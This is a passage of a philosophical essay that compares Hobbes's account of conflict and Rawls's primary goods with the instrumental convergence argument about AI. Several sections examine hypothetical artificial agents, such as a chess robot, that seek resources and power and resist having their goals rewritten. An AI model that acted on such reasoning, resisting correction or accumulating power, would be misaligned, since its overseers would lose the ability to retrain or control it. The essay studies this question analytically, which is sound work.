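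In *Hobbes's State of Nature* (2015), Hun Chung argues that Hobbes considered uncertainty, not an egoistic psychology, the primary cause of conflict, and that earlier models had missed this. His model includes both modest players and dominators, who prefer conquest to peace. Players don't know which kind they are facing, but they hold beliefs about it that follow the rules of probability. Schaefer and Sohn report that war is the model's only equilibrium (the only outcome in which nobody could do better by changing their own choice) if either dominators make up a large enough share of the population or people place an arbitrarily high value on their own lives.

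A small calculation, with invented numbers and a simpler game than Chung's, shows how the two conditions are connected. Suppose that a modest person values mutual peace at 3, attacking a peaceful neighbour at 2, a fight in which both attack at 1, and being attacked while unprepared at −20. If *p* is the chance that the neighbour attacks, staying peaceful is worth 3 − 23*p* on average and attacking is worth 2 − *p*. Attacking is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent. If dominators make up more than that share of the population, every modest person who knows this will attack, and everyone will be at war. A greater fear of death lowers the threshold. If being attacked while unprepared is worth −200, for example, the threshold is about half of one per cent.

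Schaefer and Sohn do not think this is quite Hobbes's argument. Chung still needs a certain number of dominators unless people would refuse even the smallest risk to their lives, whatever the benefit. Hobbes did call preservation the greatest of goods in *De Homine*, but he also wrote there that the pains of life can be so great that people count death among the goods. Peter Vanderschraaf (2006) needed fewer dominators. In his computer simulation, people learned from experience how to treat strangers, and even a tiny proportion of dominators moved the whole population towards war. With none, the population could stay at peace.

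Schaefer and Sohn argue that Hobbes doesn't need anyone to enjoy conquest for his argument to lead to war. On their reading, he has already reached war in chapter 13 before he mentions such people, and he introduces them with "Also", as an additional reason. This is a good point about the order of his argument, but the word "otherwise" suggests that modest people would live at ease if there were no conquerors. Hobbes may not have decided between the two views, since he was giving readers several reasons to fear life without government and didn't need to work out the fewest that would be enough.

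Schaefer and Sohn's own model includes people ranging from altruists to aggressors and assumes they care how much they have compared with others. Nobody knows how much anyone else cares about this, and trust breaks down until everyone is at war. Schaefer and Sohn claim this happens even without dominators. But a concern with having more than others is already close to what Hobbes calls glory, so the model does not show that a bare wish to survive would be enough to cause war.

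### Glory as the main cause

Gabriella Slomp (1990), in *The Significance of Glory in the Political Theory of Thomas Hobbes*, reconstructs Hobbes's theory from a small set of assumptions and asks which of them his conclusions depend on. She argues that the most important is that some people seek glory, which she describes as regarding superiority over others as the greatest of pleasures. In her reconstruction, the assumption that everyone puts their own preservation above everything else is redundant, because Hobbes can derive both the state of war and the conditions for peace without it.

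In her later work, which Robison quotes, Slomp says that a glory-seeker would have no use for a plentiful Eden enjoyed alone, because he wants dominion over other human beings. Philip Pettit makes a related point about goods that consist in having a higher position than someone else, which one person can have only if others go without. A good year can end a scarcity of food or land, but people who want power in this sense will still be rivals, because they cannot all be superior to one another.

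Odzuck reports that Hampton also acknowledged in 1989 that she had played down the effect of glory-seeking on warfare in her earlier work on Hobbes.

Slomp's claim conflicts less with the argument from insecurity than it seems to. She argues that Hobbes distinguishes between ultimate and proximate causes of war, a distinction she traces to the Greek historian Thucydides. Glory may be the ultimate cause of a war even if most people fight out of fear. This reading would fit the passage about modest bounds very well, but it fits chapter 11 less well. Hobbes explains the desire for power there by the difficulty of keeping what one has, and mentions fame only as one of several desires that may follow. Slomp has a good case that a few glory-seekers are enough to start the conflict, but the argument from insecurity is still needed to explain why everyone else joins in.

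### The fear of death

Omohundro and Bostrom think an artificial agent's reason to survive comes from its other goals. A chess robot whose only goal is that good chess be played may lose that reason if a better program is ready to replace it.

Hobbes treats the fear of death as something people feel, whether or not they have reasoned that they need to survive to achieve their other goals. In chapter 13 he says that people fight principally for their own conservation and only sometimes for pleasure, and he lists the fear of death among the passions. Someone who wanted to live only to see his projects completed would be consoled to hear that somebody more competent will take them over, but a dying man usually would not be. One could try to derive the fear from the rest of Hobbes's psychology, since death ends all desires and any chance of satisfying them. Strauss went further than Hobbes in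 a passage quoted by Odzuck, where he said that reason is powerless by itself and that people would not think of preserving their lives as the most urgent good if the fear of death did not compel them to.

A goal can be basic without being stronger than every other goal. Hobbes treats the fear of death as basic, but his people sometimes prefer death to great pain, and they risk their lives over insults. A derived goal can also be very strong if nearly everything else an agent wants depends on it. Hobbes and the AI researchers differ on what would make the goal of self-preservation go away. An artificial agent of the kind Omohundro describes should stop protecting itself once surviving no longer helps it achieve its goal, whereas a Hobbesian person's fear of death does not depend on its serving another goal.

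The fear of death drives people to strike first when they have no protection, but it also heads Hobbes's list of the passions that incline them to peace, followed by the desire for a comfortable life and the hope of obtaining one by their own work. People who all fear death can start negotiating from that shared fear, whatever else they want. Two artificial agents with different goals could each have a reason to survive and still lack this common ground, since either might accept its own destruction if that served its goal well enough.

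### Power wanted for itself

The AI argument treats power purely as a means. Hobbes's modest people also want it as a means. They reason much as Omohundro's robot does, that they may lose whatever they care about unless they are strong enough to protect it. But the people who enjoy conquest already have what their security requires, and they seek more because they like contemplating their own power, which has become a final goal for them.

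Glory is therefore not an example of instrumental convergence. We can predict that people will seek more power than they have a use for only if we know something about their final goals. Hobbes claims to know about these goals from observing people. Omohundro's argument does not imply that a chess-playing robot would value having more electricity than other robots for its own sake.

The two motives are hard to separate in practice. Schaefer and Sohn point out that in the state of nature a reputation for weakness or mercy invites attack, while a reputation for strength deters it and brings allies. A man who fights over a smile may be proud, or he may have calculated that being seen to tolerate small insults would soon bring larger attacks. But Hobbes's conqueror would fight even if nobody else would ever hear of it, as long as he could admire himself afterwards.

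## Rawls's primary goods and the argument that anyone would want them

Hobbes argues that people's desires bring them into conflict. Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), starts instead with people who do not know what they desire. He proposed that the right principles of justice for a society's main institutions are the ones free and equal people would agree on in a fair situation. He calls this imagined situation the original position and says it corresponds to the state of nature in older theories of the social contract. His models are Locke, Rousseau and Kant. He remarks in a footnote that *Leviathan*, for all its greatness, "raises special problems", but does not say there what they are.

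### Choosing without knowing one's ends

People who know their own circumstances tend to favour principles that suit them. In Rawls's example, a man who knew he was rich might propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, and a man who knew he was poor would probably propose the opposite. To prevent this, Rawls puts the parties behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics, politics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, intelligence or strength, which generation they belong to, or even whether they are inclined to take risks.

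The parties also do not know their own conceptions of the good, meaning the ends that make their lives worthwhile, so a Catholic or an opera lover can't tailor principles to favour Catholics or opera. But someone who doesn't know whether she is a nun, a gambler or a botanist seems to have no reason to prefer one set of institutions to another, and Rawls asks whether the parties are reduced to guessing. In his preface he thanks the philosopher Allan Gibbard, whose objections to the veil in an early draft convinced him that he needed a theory of the good, which led to the notion of primary goods.

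Rawls needs an assumption about what the parties want that leaves open their ultimate aims. In section 40 of the book, he rejects solving the problem by giving every party the same definite aim, such as pleasure or the welfare of others, because the argument would then show only that the principles suit people whose ends are compatible with hedonism or altruism.

### The definition and the list

In section 11, Rawls introduces primary goods as things that every rational person "is presumed to want" because they are normally useful whatever that person's plan of life. The social primary goods are rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and self-respect, which he later calls perhaps the most important. The natural primary goods include health, vigour, intelligence and imagination. Social institutions affect these too, for example by providing clean water, but they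 control them less directly than they control who can vote. The principles of justice therefore distribute only the social goods.

Section 15 gives a stronger definition. Primary goods are now things a rational person wants "whatever else he wants", and Rawls calls them necessary means to any system of ends. He also says that people would prefer more of them to less.

There are three different claims here: primary goods are useful for every plan, they are necessary, and anyone would want more of them. A bicycle in a small town might be useful for every plan without being necessary for any. A traveller needs a passport to go abroad, but a second passport usually adds nothing. Rawls needs the claim about quantity most, since the parties have to compare principles that would give them different amounts. He argues that people with more of these goods can generally expect more success in carrying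 out their intentions, and can take up ends that they could not otherwise have reasonably considered. This is plausible for money over a wide range, but less obvious for authority, which takes up time that its holder might have wanted for something else.

A person can also prefer more primary goods to fewer and still care little about the difference. When Rawls argues that the parties should choose cautiously, by comparing the worst outcomes of each option, one of his conditions is that the chooser cares "very little, if anything" for gains above a secure minimum.

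### Being free to decline

In section 25, Rawls assumes that the parties prefer more primary goods to less, but he admits an exception. Once the veil of ignorance is lifted, some of them may find that "for religious or other reasons" they do not want more. He thinks it is still rational for them, behind the veil, to suppose that they do, since no one will force them to accept more than they wish and no one suffers from a greater liberty.

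Suppose two sets of principles differ only in that the first would give each person an income of 20 and the second would give each person 15. A party who turns out to be an ascetic and wants only 15 does equally well under either, because he can give the extra 5 away. A party who turns out to want 20 does better under the first. The first set is therefore never worse for anyone choosing and is sometimes better, which decision theorists call weak dominance.

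This argument would work even if 99 people in 100 were ascetics, as long as each could give the surplus away without trouble. This helps Rawls, because his parties do not know how common ascetics are. If people could not decline, the parties would have to weigh the harm of having too much against the harm of having too little, and they would need to know how likely each was. So for anyone who may not want more, the argument depends almost entirely on the freedom to decline.

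People are freer to refuse some primary goods than others. They can give money away, resign from an office or stay at home on election day, but refusing can be hard, as it might be for a gambler who has come into money. A person can also refuse only their own share. If a town repeals a law that made every shop close on the Sabbath, a shopkeeper may still choose to close, but she will lose customers to neighbours who open. The principles that the parties choose set everyone's liberties and incomes, so the parties cannot treat accepting or refusing a good as a private choice that affects only the person who makes it. Critics soon pressed this point.

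Hobbes's modest people cannot safely refuse more power in this way. Rawls's parties can count on being able to refuse a larger share because they assume everyone will comply with the principles they choose, so an ascetic can live on 15 without fear that others will take it.

### The thin theory of the good

In sections 60 to 63, Rawls explains why primary goods are good. He calls the account a thin theory because it leaves out morality. If the parties' idea of a good life already included acting justly, the argument for the principles of justice would be circular. A fuller account of goodness, including moral virtue, can come only after the principles are in place.

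The theory starts with simple objects. A good watch has the properties it is rational to want in a watch, such as keeping accurate time and not being too heavy. What is good for someone also depends on their circumstances, abilities and aims. The last step is to assess whether the aims themselves are rational. Being good in this sense doesn't make something morally good, and Rawls points out that one can call a man a good assassin without approving of assassination.

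Rawls judges a person's aims by looking at their plan of life as a whole. A plan is rational if it is consistent with certain principles of choice and if the person would choose it after careful thought, knowing the relevant facts. The plan need not be detailed. For example, people know that they will always want to eat, but they wait until they see the menu to choose a dish.

Rawls gives three main principles of choice. The first, the principle of effective means, is that a person should achieve a given aim with the least means possible, or achieve as much as possible with given means. The second, the principle of inclusiveness, is that one plan is better than another if it would achieve everything the other would and something more. If a traveller can do everything in Paris that she wanted to do in Rome, and other things besides, she should go to Paris. The third is that one plan is better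 than another if it makes some aims more likely to be achieved and none less likely.

Rawls argues, roughly, that whatever a person's ends are, it is rational to pursue them effectively and to achieve more of them if possible. Liberty, opportunity and wealth let people carry out more plans, and carry them out more fully. So we can conclude that a rational person will want these primary goods, and will want more of them, without knowing what that person's plan is.

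The first step of the argument is hard to deny when someone's ends are already fixed. It is easier to doubt over a whole life, because a person also chooses which interests to develop. Rawls imagines someone who says he misses nothing by never acquiring a wish he would then have to satisfy. Such a person might keep his wants few and need very little. Rawls replies partly with what he calls the Aristotelian Principle, which holds that people enjoy exercising their abilities, and enjoy it more as the abilities become more complex. This is a claim about human psychology, and someone whose choices are entirely consistent could still fail to fit it.

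The second step also depends on facts about the world. Rawls does not derive the list from principles of rational choice alone, none of which mentions income. He says it "seems evident" that the goods fit the description, and in section 40 he says that wanting them is part of being rational "given human nature". He assumes that people live among others, with moderate scarcity and competing claims. His theory does not cover God and pure intelligences, which are free of these limits. Bostrom's thesis covers agents that may share neither human psychology nor human needs, so he cannot take this step from Rawls and needs a separate argument that resources would be useful to them. In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls says he had left it ambiguous whether the list rests on psychology or on a moral ideal of the person.

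### Ends that may change

The thin theory describes a person carrying out a plan, but people also form plans and give them up. Buchanan (1975) uses this to defend Rawls in *Revisability and Rational Choice*. Someone who may revise their conception of the good has reason to want means that would suit many conceptions, including ones they do not now hold. Rawls had come close to this argument with his principle of postponement, under which, other things being equal, we should keep several options open if we may later want one of them but do not know which.

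Suppose Ruth thinks she is equally likely to become a violin maker, a nurse or a surveyor. Her grandmother offers her either money or a set of violin-making tools, which she must promise never to sell. The money will be worth 6 to her whatever she becomes, while the tools will be worth 10 if she makes violins and nothing otherwise. On average the tools are worth 10 × 1/3, or about 3.3, so she should take the money. She should take the tools only if the chance that she will make violins is above six in ten.

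Ruth has reason to prefer the money because she doesn't know what her career will be. If she knew she would make violins, the tools would be better, since an all-purpose means is often worse for a given purpose than something made for it. The parties in the original position are like Ruth at eighteen but know even less, since she can name three careers and guess how likely each one is.

Now suppose that Ruth is a 25-year-old apprentice violin maker and is sure she wants to make violins. If she thinks there is an even chance that she will soon want to do something else, the tools are worth 5 on average and the money is still worth 6. Buchanan's argument therefore also applies to people who know their ends, if they admit that those ends might change. This makes it more useful to Rawls than an argument that relies only on ignorance, since real citizens are not behind a veil.

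Ruth needs liberty as well as money. She has to be able to find out what nurses do, talk to people who regret becoming nurses, and leave her apprenticeship without going to prison for it. Buchanan argues that people need liberty to form and revise a conception of the good in a rationally informed way. He compares this with John Stuart Mill's argument that people need freedom to experiment to discover what makes them happy, and that society is happier if everyone has this freedom. Buchanan does not assume that people pursue their own happiness or have selfish ends, so his argument applies equally to a missionary who is beginning to doubt her mission.

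Hobbes's people also provide for desires they do not yet have, but their desires change with the body, as when they grow hungry or old, and these changes require no reflection. Buchanan is concerned with changes that a person makes for reasons, so information and freedom of thought matter much more in his argument.

The argument has less force for someone who does not want to serve the ends they may later adopt. It works for Ruth only if she cares now about what she will want at forty. If she saw giving up violins as corruption, she might take the tools because they would make it harder to leave. The artificial agents that Omohundro and Bostrom describe are more like Ruth in this second case, since they have reason to prevent their goals from changing. They may still want flexible means, but their reason would be that they do not know what circumstances they will meet. For example, a chess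 robot that will never want anything but chess may not know who its next opponent is.

### Why the parties do not compare themselves with each other

Rawls assumes that the parties take no interest in one another's interests. This does not make them egoists, because the ends they are trying to protect may be entirely unselfish. Buchanan complains that many critics missed this. A person devoted to famine relief will still want liberty and money to pursue it.

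Rawls also assumes that the parties do not feel envy, an assumption that Adrian Piper's *Rawls's Instrumentalism* lists separately from their lack of interest in one another. An envious person, in Rawls's sense, would accept a loss if it meant that others also had less. The parties would not accept such a loss. Each wants the highest possible "absolute score", regardless of how others score. Rawls adds that the comparison with a game does not really work, because the parties are not trying to win.

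For example, suppose Anne and Ben have 10 each under one arrangement, while under another Anne has 12 and Ben has 20. A party who knew only that she would be one of the two would prefer the second arrangement, because both people have more under it. A person who lived for glory, in Hobbes's sense, might prefer the first if she expected to be Anne, because she would rather be Ben's equal than his inferior.

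But Anne could also prefer the first arrangement without envy or vanity. Suppose that the numbers measure power in the state of nature, and that her chance of keeping what she has is again her share of the total. Her chance is one half under the first arrangement and 12 out of 32, or three eighths, under the second, so she is less safe even though her power has grown. If amounts are to count in themselves, Rawls therefore needs both the absence of envy and a society in which Ben cannot use his 20 against her.

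Rawls knows that real people are envious. He first works out which principles the parties would choose if they felt no envy, partly because envy tends to make everyone worse off. He then argues that a society that followed those principles would not produce enough envy to make it unstable. Even in the first stage, he assumes only that people do not mind an inequality if it stays within certain limits and they do not think it unjust.

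Self-respect, however, is comparative to some extent, because people's secure sense of their own worth may depend on how others treat them and how far below others they stand. In the preface Rawls says that he made self-respect a primary good partly because David Diamond had objected that his discussion of equality ignored status. Authority is also partly comparative. An office of command requires people to obey it, so not everyone in a society can be in charge, even if everyone has a higher income than their parents had.

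### Goods that others must grant

The rights on Rawls's list depend on a society's rules. He says that the rules of its main institutions determine whether its people are free, and he describes liberty as "a certain pattern of social forms". A strong man can stop his neighbours from silencing him, but he cannot give himself a right to speak that they are bound to respect. Most of the powers on Hobbes's list also depend on other people, but a person can get many of them by frightening or deceiving others, and can use them before anyone has agreed to any rules.

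In Hobbes's state of nature, the obvious way to become more powerful is to master other people. Rawls's first principle of justice gives each person the most extensive basic liberty compatible with a similar liberty for everyone else. The parties cannot seek special liberties for themselves because, behind the veil of ignorance, they do not know who they are, so each can get more liberty only by choosing principles that give it to everyone.

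### What the claim is for

Rawls uses the parties' wish for as many primary goods as possible to work out which principles are fair. Unlike Hobbes, he is not trying to explain or predict how real people behave. He calls the parties "theoretically defined individuals" and warns readers not to confuse their motives with those of people in everyday life. Someone who accepts his principles and has a sense of justice may give up advantages she could easily have taken. A monk who refuses more money is therefore not a counterexample to Rawls's assumption about the parties.

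Sharadin therefore treats the claim as being about the reasons people have when they decide on political arrangements. He says they have reason to secure a minimally acceptable distribution of primary goods. This is weaker than Rawls's 1971 assumption that the parties would try to get the highest total they could.

But the claim has a second use, in which facts about real people matter more. Rawls proposes that a society should compare its members' positions by their shares of primary goods, rather than by their happiness or the success of their plans. He defends this as an agreement to compare people only by things that "it is assumed they all prefer more of". If the assumption is false of some citizens, they can still decline what they do not want, but society may judge them well off when, by their own standards, they are not.

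## Whether everyone wants primary goods, and how Rawls changed his answer

Critics soon argued that such citizens exist. *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, summarizes several of their objections.

In 1973 Adina Schwartz imagined that one of the parties in Rawls's original position turns out to be a socialist. Schwartz argued that if the parties choose principles on the assumption that they want more primary goods rather than fewer, they help to create a society based on a preference for more wealth over less. Once the veil of ignorance lifts, the socialist finds that she cannot accept the society she agreed to.

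Suppose Clara thinks that a good life consists of shared work among people who do not care about getting richer, and she belongs to a cooperative printing shop. The rules of her society encourage everyone to raise their income, so rival printers offer her colleagues better wages, and they leave one by one. Clara can turn down every offer she gets and still lose the shop, because the main threat to her plan is other people's desire for wealth.

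Thomas Nagel objected in the same year that the idea of primary goods favours individualistic plans over those that depend on how people live together. The parties might therefore commit themselves to arrangements that go against their deepest convictions.

An invented example shows how this could happen. One set of principles gives everyone an income of 20 and lets anyone sell their land. Another gives everyone 15 and lets a village keep its fields in common permanently. Dan wants to sail round the world. His success depends only on his income, so he scores 20 under the first set and 15 under the second. Ewa wants to farm with her neighbours as her grandparents did. She scores 8 under the first set, because the village breaks up, and 14 under the second. Parties who compare incomes will choose the first set for both Dan and Ewa. Giving away the extra 5 would not restore Ewa's village.

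Richard Miller's example was someone who turns out to belong to a ruling class and to have an acute need for wealth and power. Such a person would need more than the fair share Rawls offers, so he would hardly complain that it was too much.

Michael Teitelman had made a more basic objection in 1972. He thought Rawls had assumed an individualistic view of human nature when he described the people in the original position. It is not surprising that separate individuals, each wanting the means to carry out a private plan, would choose the institutions of a liberal society, so the reasoning is circular even if it is valid.

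### What the freedom to decline can answer

A monk who takes a vow of poverty because money is useless to him can decline it, as Rawls said in 1971, and be no worse off. But people also take such vows because they think wealth corrupts. A monk who is afraid of giving in to temptation may want to be unable to accept money, rather than free to refuse it for decades. A liberal state doesn't give him that, because it lets him break the vow as well as take it.

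The freedom to decline therefore solves the problem of goods that are useless to someone, but not of goods that do harm, either because having the option is itself a temptation or because other people destroy something in pursuing them, as happens to Clara. It does not help Ewa either. Income is useful to her, and she may well want more, but it does much less for her plan than for Dan's.

Ewa's case is the hardest for Rawls because it is consistent with his claim that everyone wants primary goods. Nagel could accept that claim and still say that the list is biased. The bias matters less for predicting behaviour. If Dan and Ewa both have some use for money, we can predict that both will take it when they can do so without giving anything up, even if Dan gets more out of it. But Rawls wants to use the list to decide which institutions are fair, and for that purpose it matters a great deal whether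 the goods serve some plans much better than others.

### From what people want to what citizens need

Rawls began to revise his account in February and March 1975, when he changed the text of *A Theory of Justice* for the German edition. Later translations followed the new version, but the revised English edition did not appear until 1999. In its preface, dated November 1990, Rawls calls the original account of primary goods a serious weakness.

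Rawls replied to the charge of bias in "Fairness to Goodness", also from 1975. He argued that principles of justice have to be fair to people, and that they can be even if some conceptions of the good do better under them than others. On this view, Ewa's plan may suffer, but that alone does not mean she has been wronged.

Rawls could not say what fairness to people requires without an account of what people are like. In *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory*, lectures he gave at Columbia University, Rawls (1980) said he wanted to set out the Kantian roots of his theory more clearly. *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (Rawls 1981) draws on those lectures to describe citizens as having two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act from them. The other is the ability to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good.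 People who have both to a sufficient degree count as equal citizens, whatever their other talents.

Primary goods are now the social conditions and all-purpose means that people generally need to develop and use these two powers and to pursue their own ends. Rawls says that one finds them by starting with a conception of the person and then applying knowledge of how societies work, not by surveying history for the ends people usually share and asking what those ends require. There may be few or no such ends, and any that exist may not be useful for a theory of justice. He says that this part of the lecture draws on the 1980 text, so the change probably goes back at least that far.

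This departure from the convergence argument is easy to overstate, because that argument never depended on people sharing ends, and Rawls still says that primary goods are "all-purpose means for a sufficiently wide range of final ends". But usefulness for many ends no longer qualifies something as a primary good. A reputation for ruthlessness, for example, would help with many plans, and Hobbes would certainly call it power, but it does not follow that citizens need one to cooperate as equals.

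Rawls allows that in a large modern society the political liberties matter less to most people's conceptions of the good than other liberties do. Their role may largely be to protect those other liberties, which he thinks is enough to make them primary goods. On this view, someone who never votes and finds politics tedious still needs the political liberties, because without them she might lose her freedom to worship or to read what she likes.

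In the lecture, Rawls applies the phrase "all-purpose means" to primary goods in general, but when he goes through the list he uses it only for income and wealth, which he says have an exchange value. He calls the basic liberties "background institutional conditions." Freedom of movement and of occupation lets people pursue different ends and act on a decision to change them. Offices and positions of responsibility give scope to people's capacity to govern themselves, and the social bases of self-respect help them pursue their aims with confidence. Money fits the phrase best, since people can keep it and decide later what to spend it on. Freedom of conscience fits less well, because it is more the absence of an obstacle than something people use for a particular task.

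Rawls also narrowed the range of ends that primary goods serve. In 1971 he described them as things a rational man wants "whatever else he wants". In 1981 he claimed only that they serve a sufficiently wide range of ends, and he said that the basic liberties protect conceptions of the good within the limits of justice. A man who plans to persecute his neighbours is no longer an objection to the list of primary goods, because a theory of justice does not have to help him.

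In *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), Rawls contrasts his view with a utilitarian approach common in economics, which treats all rational members of society as pursuing one common good, the greatest total utility. He instead treats society as a cooperative venture with fair terms, and he holds citizens responsible for their ends. If one person is happy with bread and beans and another is miserable without expensive wine, the second has no claim to a larger income for that reason, since citizens can adjust what they want to what they can fairly expect. This is a better reply to the wine drinker than to Ewa, who wants neighbours who will stay rather than anything expensive.

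By the time of the 1990 preface, the change is explicit. Primary goods are what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a complete life, and Rawls contrasts these needs with their preferences and desires. He says that the 1975 revisions moved in this direction but that the 1982 essay states the view more fully. A citizen who would rather not have a primary good is therefore no longer a counterexample. A man may not want a lawyer, for instance, but it does not follow that he has no need of one when the police arrest him. (The economist Amartya Sen objected that people also differ in what they can do with the same goods.)

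### How well the new account meets the critics

Rawls partly answers Schwartz's socialist. In the 1981 lecture, the basic right to personal property covers enough to support a person's independence and self-respect. It includes neither a right to own factories and land nor a right to share in controlling them under social ownership. In the preface, Rawls leaves open whether a country should choose a liberal form of socialism or what he calls a property-owning democracy, which spreads the ownership of capital widely. Clara might live happily under liberal socialism, but the choice depends on her country's history and traditions, and income and wealth would still be primary goods under either system.

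In *Political Liberalism* (1993), which reprints the 1981 lecture, Rawls concedes to Nagel that no society can make room for every way of life. Some will die out under just institutions, and their disappearance may be a real loss. But he rejects the charge of arbitrary bias. In his essay *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, he calls it a misunderstanding to think that a liberal theory can use only instrumental ideas of the good, or that it must be biased towards individualism if it uses others. Rawls can point out that churches, farms and trade unions all need freedom of association and money, so primary goods help groups as well as individuals. That is true, but these goods help Ewa only if enough of her neighbours want to go on farming together when they are free to sell.

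In his later theory, Rawls himself says that the list of primary goods presupposes a certain kind of person, much as Teitelman had charged. He adds that this is a conception of how citizens regard one another in politics, not an ideal for private life, so he sees nothing to criticize in people who take their religion on faith and never examine it. Because Rawls no longer claims to derive the list from rationality alone, his argument is no longer circular in the way Teitelman described. But someone who rejects his conception of citizens now has less reason to accept the list.

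Rawls comes close to admitting this when he discusses freedom of conscience. The parties do not know whether the people they represent belong to a majority religion or a minority one. He says that accepting less religious freedom in the hope of being in the majority would show that they did not take religious convictions seriously. If someone replies that, for enough money, it would always be rational to give up part of one's freedom to worship, Rawls says the discussion has reached an impasse. He suggests that one way to go on is to try to show that the whole scheme of liberties belongs to a workable conception of justice that fits the deepest convictions of a democratic society. An argument that worked for people with any ends would not need to appeal to those convictions.

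### Whether instrumental reasoning can yield the principles

Piper's own criticism concerns the kind of justification Rawls can claim for his principles. If a purely instrumental reasoner would choose them whatever her ends were, nobody could reject them by pointing to unusual ends. Piper calls justifying the principles this way the Instrumentalist strategy and argues that it fails.

She thinks Rawls's early critics all assumed what she calls the continuity thesis, that the parties are mature people who know they will live in the society they are choosing. They will remember the choice and may regret it. Schwartz's socialist, who discovers her convictions too late, fits this description.

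Piper argues that if the thesis is true, Rawls faces a dilemma. Without some special motive, the parties have no reason to choose any principles of justice. David Gauthier had argued that instrumental reasoners would instead choose rules for a "private society", in which each person tries to maximize their own utility. If Rawls gives the parties a special motive, the result becomes trivial. Piper thinks this happens in the 1980 lectures, where she takes the parties to have an overriding interest in exercising their sense of justice. People who want above all to act justly will choose principles of justice. They will also care whether everyone else gets a fair share, although Rawls had said that the parties take no interest in one another's interests.

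The dilemma also applies to his readers, who will be moved by the argument only if they share the parties' special motive. If they share it, the argument works for them, but it has not shown that the principles suit people whatever their ends. If they do not, it gives them no reason to accept the principles. Piper mentions the cynic and the Hobbesian free rider, who think it naive to put justice before their own advantage.

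The best reply to the charge of triviality is in Rawls's 1981 lecture. There the parties are representatives, rather like trustees, who may treat a citizen's sense of justice only as a means to that citizen's good, although citizens care about justice for its own sake. The parties still have a reason to value it. If people can rely on one another to comply, society is more stable and needs fewer expensive and dangerous punishments, which is useful for almost any plan of life. Rawls describes the parties as "artificial agents who inhabit a construction", which is hard to reconcile with the continuity thesis.

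This makes the parties' reasoning instrumental again, but it moves the moral content into the rules that Rawls imposes on them, such as the veil of ignorance and their equal standing. He accepts this, and says in a footnote that deriving the principles from rational choice alone is "out of the question" for a Kantian view. So he and Piper agree on the main point. Rawls supports the rules by what he calls reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Piper says that attention should turn to reflective equilibrium if the continuity thesis is false.

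Even if we drop the continuity thesis, Clara can still complain about the principles as a citizen. She has to live under them, whether or not she was ever behind a veil of ignorance.

Even if Rawls could prove that people with different aims all want primary goods, he would still have to show how to divide them fairly. If two people both want the only coat, they cannot work out who should have it from the fact that everyone wants coats. Hobbes thought that they would fight over it. To reach a fair division, Rawls needs not only a list of useful things but also a premise about how the two people should treat each other.

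### Revising ends and protecting goals

Rawls's citizens have a standing interest in being able to change their ends, and in the 1981 lecture he gives two reasons for it. The first, which is close to Buchanan's argument, is that people's present way of life may not be the most rational one for them, so they need to be free to reconsider it and to make mistakes. The second is that some people want to understand why their way of life is good and to affirm it for that reason. Rawls cites John Stuart Mill's idea of making one's desires one's own, and adds that a person may do this and still end up in the religion of their childhood.

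The worry about mistakes makes sense only if a person's good can differ from what they are aiming at now. Omohundro's chess robot has no good apart from its current goal. It can discover that it has been using the wrong opening, but not that it should pursue something other than chess, because it judges every change by how much good chess will result. Almost any change to its goal looks like a loss by that standard, so it has the reason to protect its goal that Omohundro and Bostrom describe.

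But Rawls's citizens also resist some kinds of change. He presumes that people who change their religious or moral views do so through conviction and reflection rather than for wealth or status, and he wants to protect firmly held convictions from bargaining. A Quaker might listen to an argument for becoming a Catholic and still refuse a pill that would make her one. The robot would refuse the pill too, and it would have the same reason to avoid the argument if it expected the argument to change its goals.

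The monk is more like the robot than the Quaker is, because he took his vow partly to keep his future self from abandoning his present ends. He may therefore see the freedom to leave the order, which Rawls thinks every citizen needs, as a constant threat to those ends.

So whether people have an interest in revising their ends must depend on what else they want. Rawls derives this interest from his conception of citizens, and he would need another basis for attributing it to agents in general.

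### The timing problem

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that the opposite interest, in preserving one's goals, does not follow from instrumental rationality either. It distinguishes means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Defenders of instrumental convergence rely only on means-rationality because they want their claim to cover agents with almost any goal. The paper objects that an agent that gives up a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

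Suppose a man plans to catch the eight o'clock train and has to leave home by half past seven. If he decides at seven not to go and stays home, he has not failed to take the means to his end, because catching the train is no longer his end. If he had promised to visit his mother, someone could criticize him for giving up the trip, but they would be criticizing his choice of ends.

Suppose the chess robot can install a rewrite at noon that will make it want to play draughts instead. If it does, it plays no chess in the afternoon, but by then it has no goal that requires chess. If it failed at all, it failed before the change, and the paper denies that changing a goal is a failure of this kind.

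A natural reply is that the robot decides whether to install the rewrite while it still cares about chess. Suppose it expects to play 1,000 good games if it keeps its goal and 200 if it does not. If it ranks its options at one minute to noon by the number of good games that will result, it will rank the rewrite lower. Its afternoon goals do not affect the ranking. Similarly, if the man still wanted to catch his train but knowingly took a pill that would end that desire, most people would say that he had undermined his own aim.

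A defender of the timing problem could answer that means-rationality only forbids keeping an end while refusing the means to it. One can comply by taking the means or by dropping the end, and the pill is an odd but effective way to drop it. This may well be right about what rationality requires, but we can't infer from it what a machine will do if its designers built it to choose whatever scores highest by its current goal. Omohundro's argument is about agents that act in roughly this way, and the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's result in favour of preserving desires also comes from decision theory.

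The timing problem is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that every means-rational agent will protect its goals than to a prediction about machines that maximize expected value. It also doesn't undermine much of the argument about resources, since a robot that wants to play chess this morning needs electricity this morning, whatever it will want tonight. But if the paper is right, an agent could be excellent at finding means to its ends and still let those ends change. To predict that it will resist such changes, we would need to know something about how it makes decisions, just as Rawls needs to assume something about citizens to conclude that they want to be free to change their minds.

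## The AI claim: what power is and how many goals favour it

Bostrom claims that certain means help with a wide range of final goals, but he does not count the goals. Listing examples of goals that these means do or don't help with does not show what most goals are like. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to prove something about most goals at once. Some researchers expected intelligent machines to seek power, while others thought this expectation merely projected human instincts onto machines. The proof depends on which situations an agent can reach from which others, not on psychology.

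### The model and the formula

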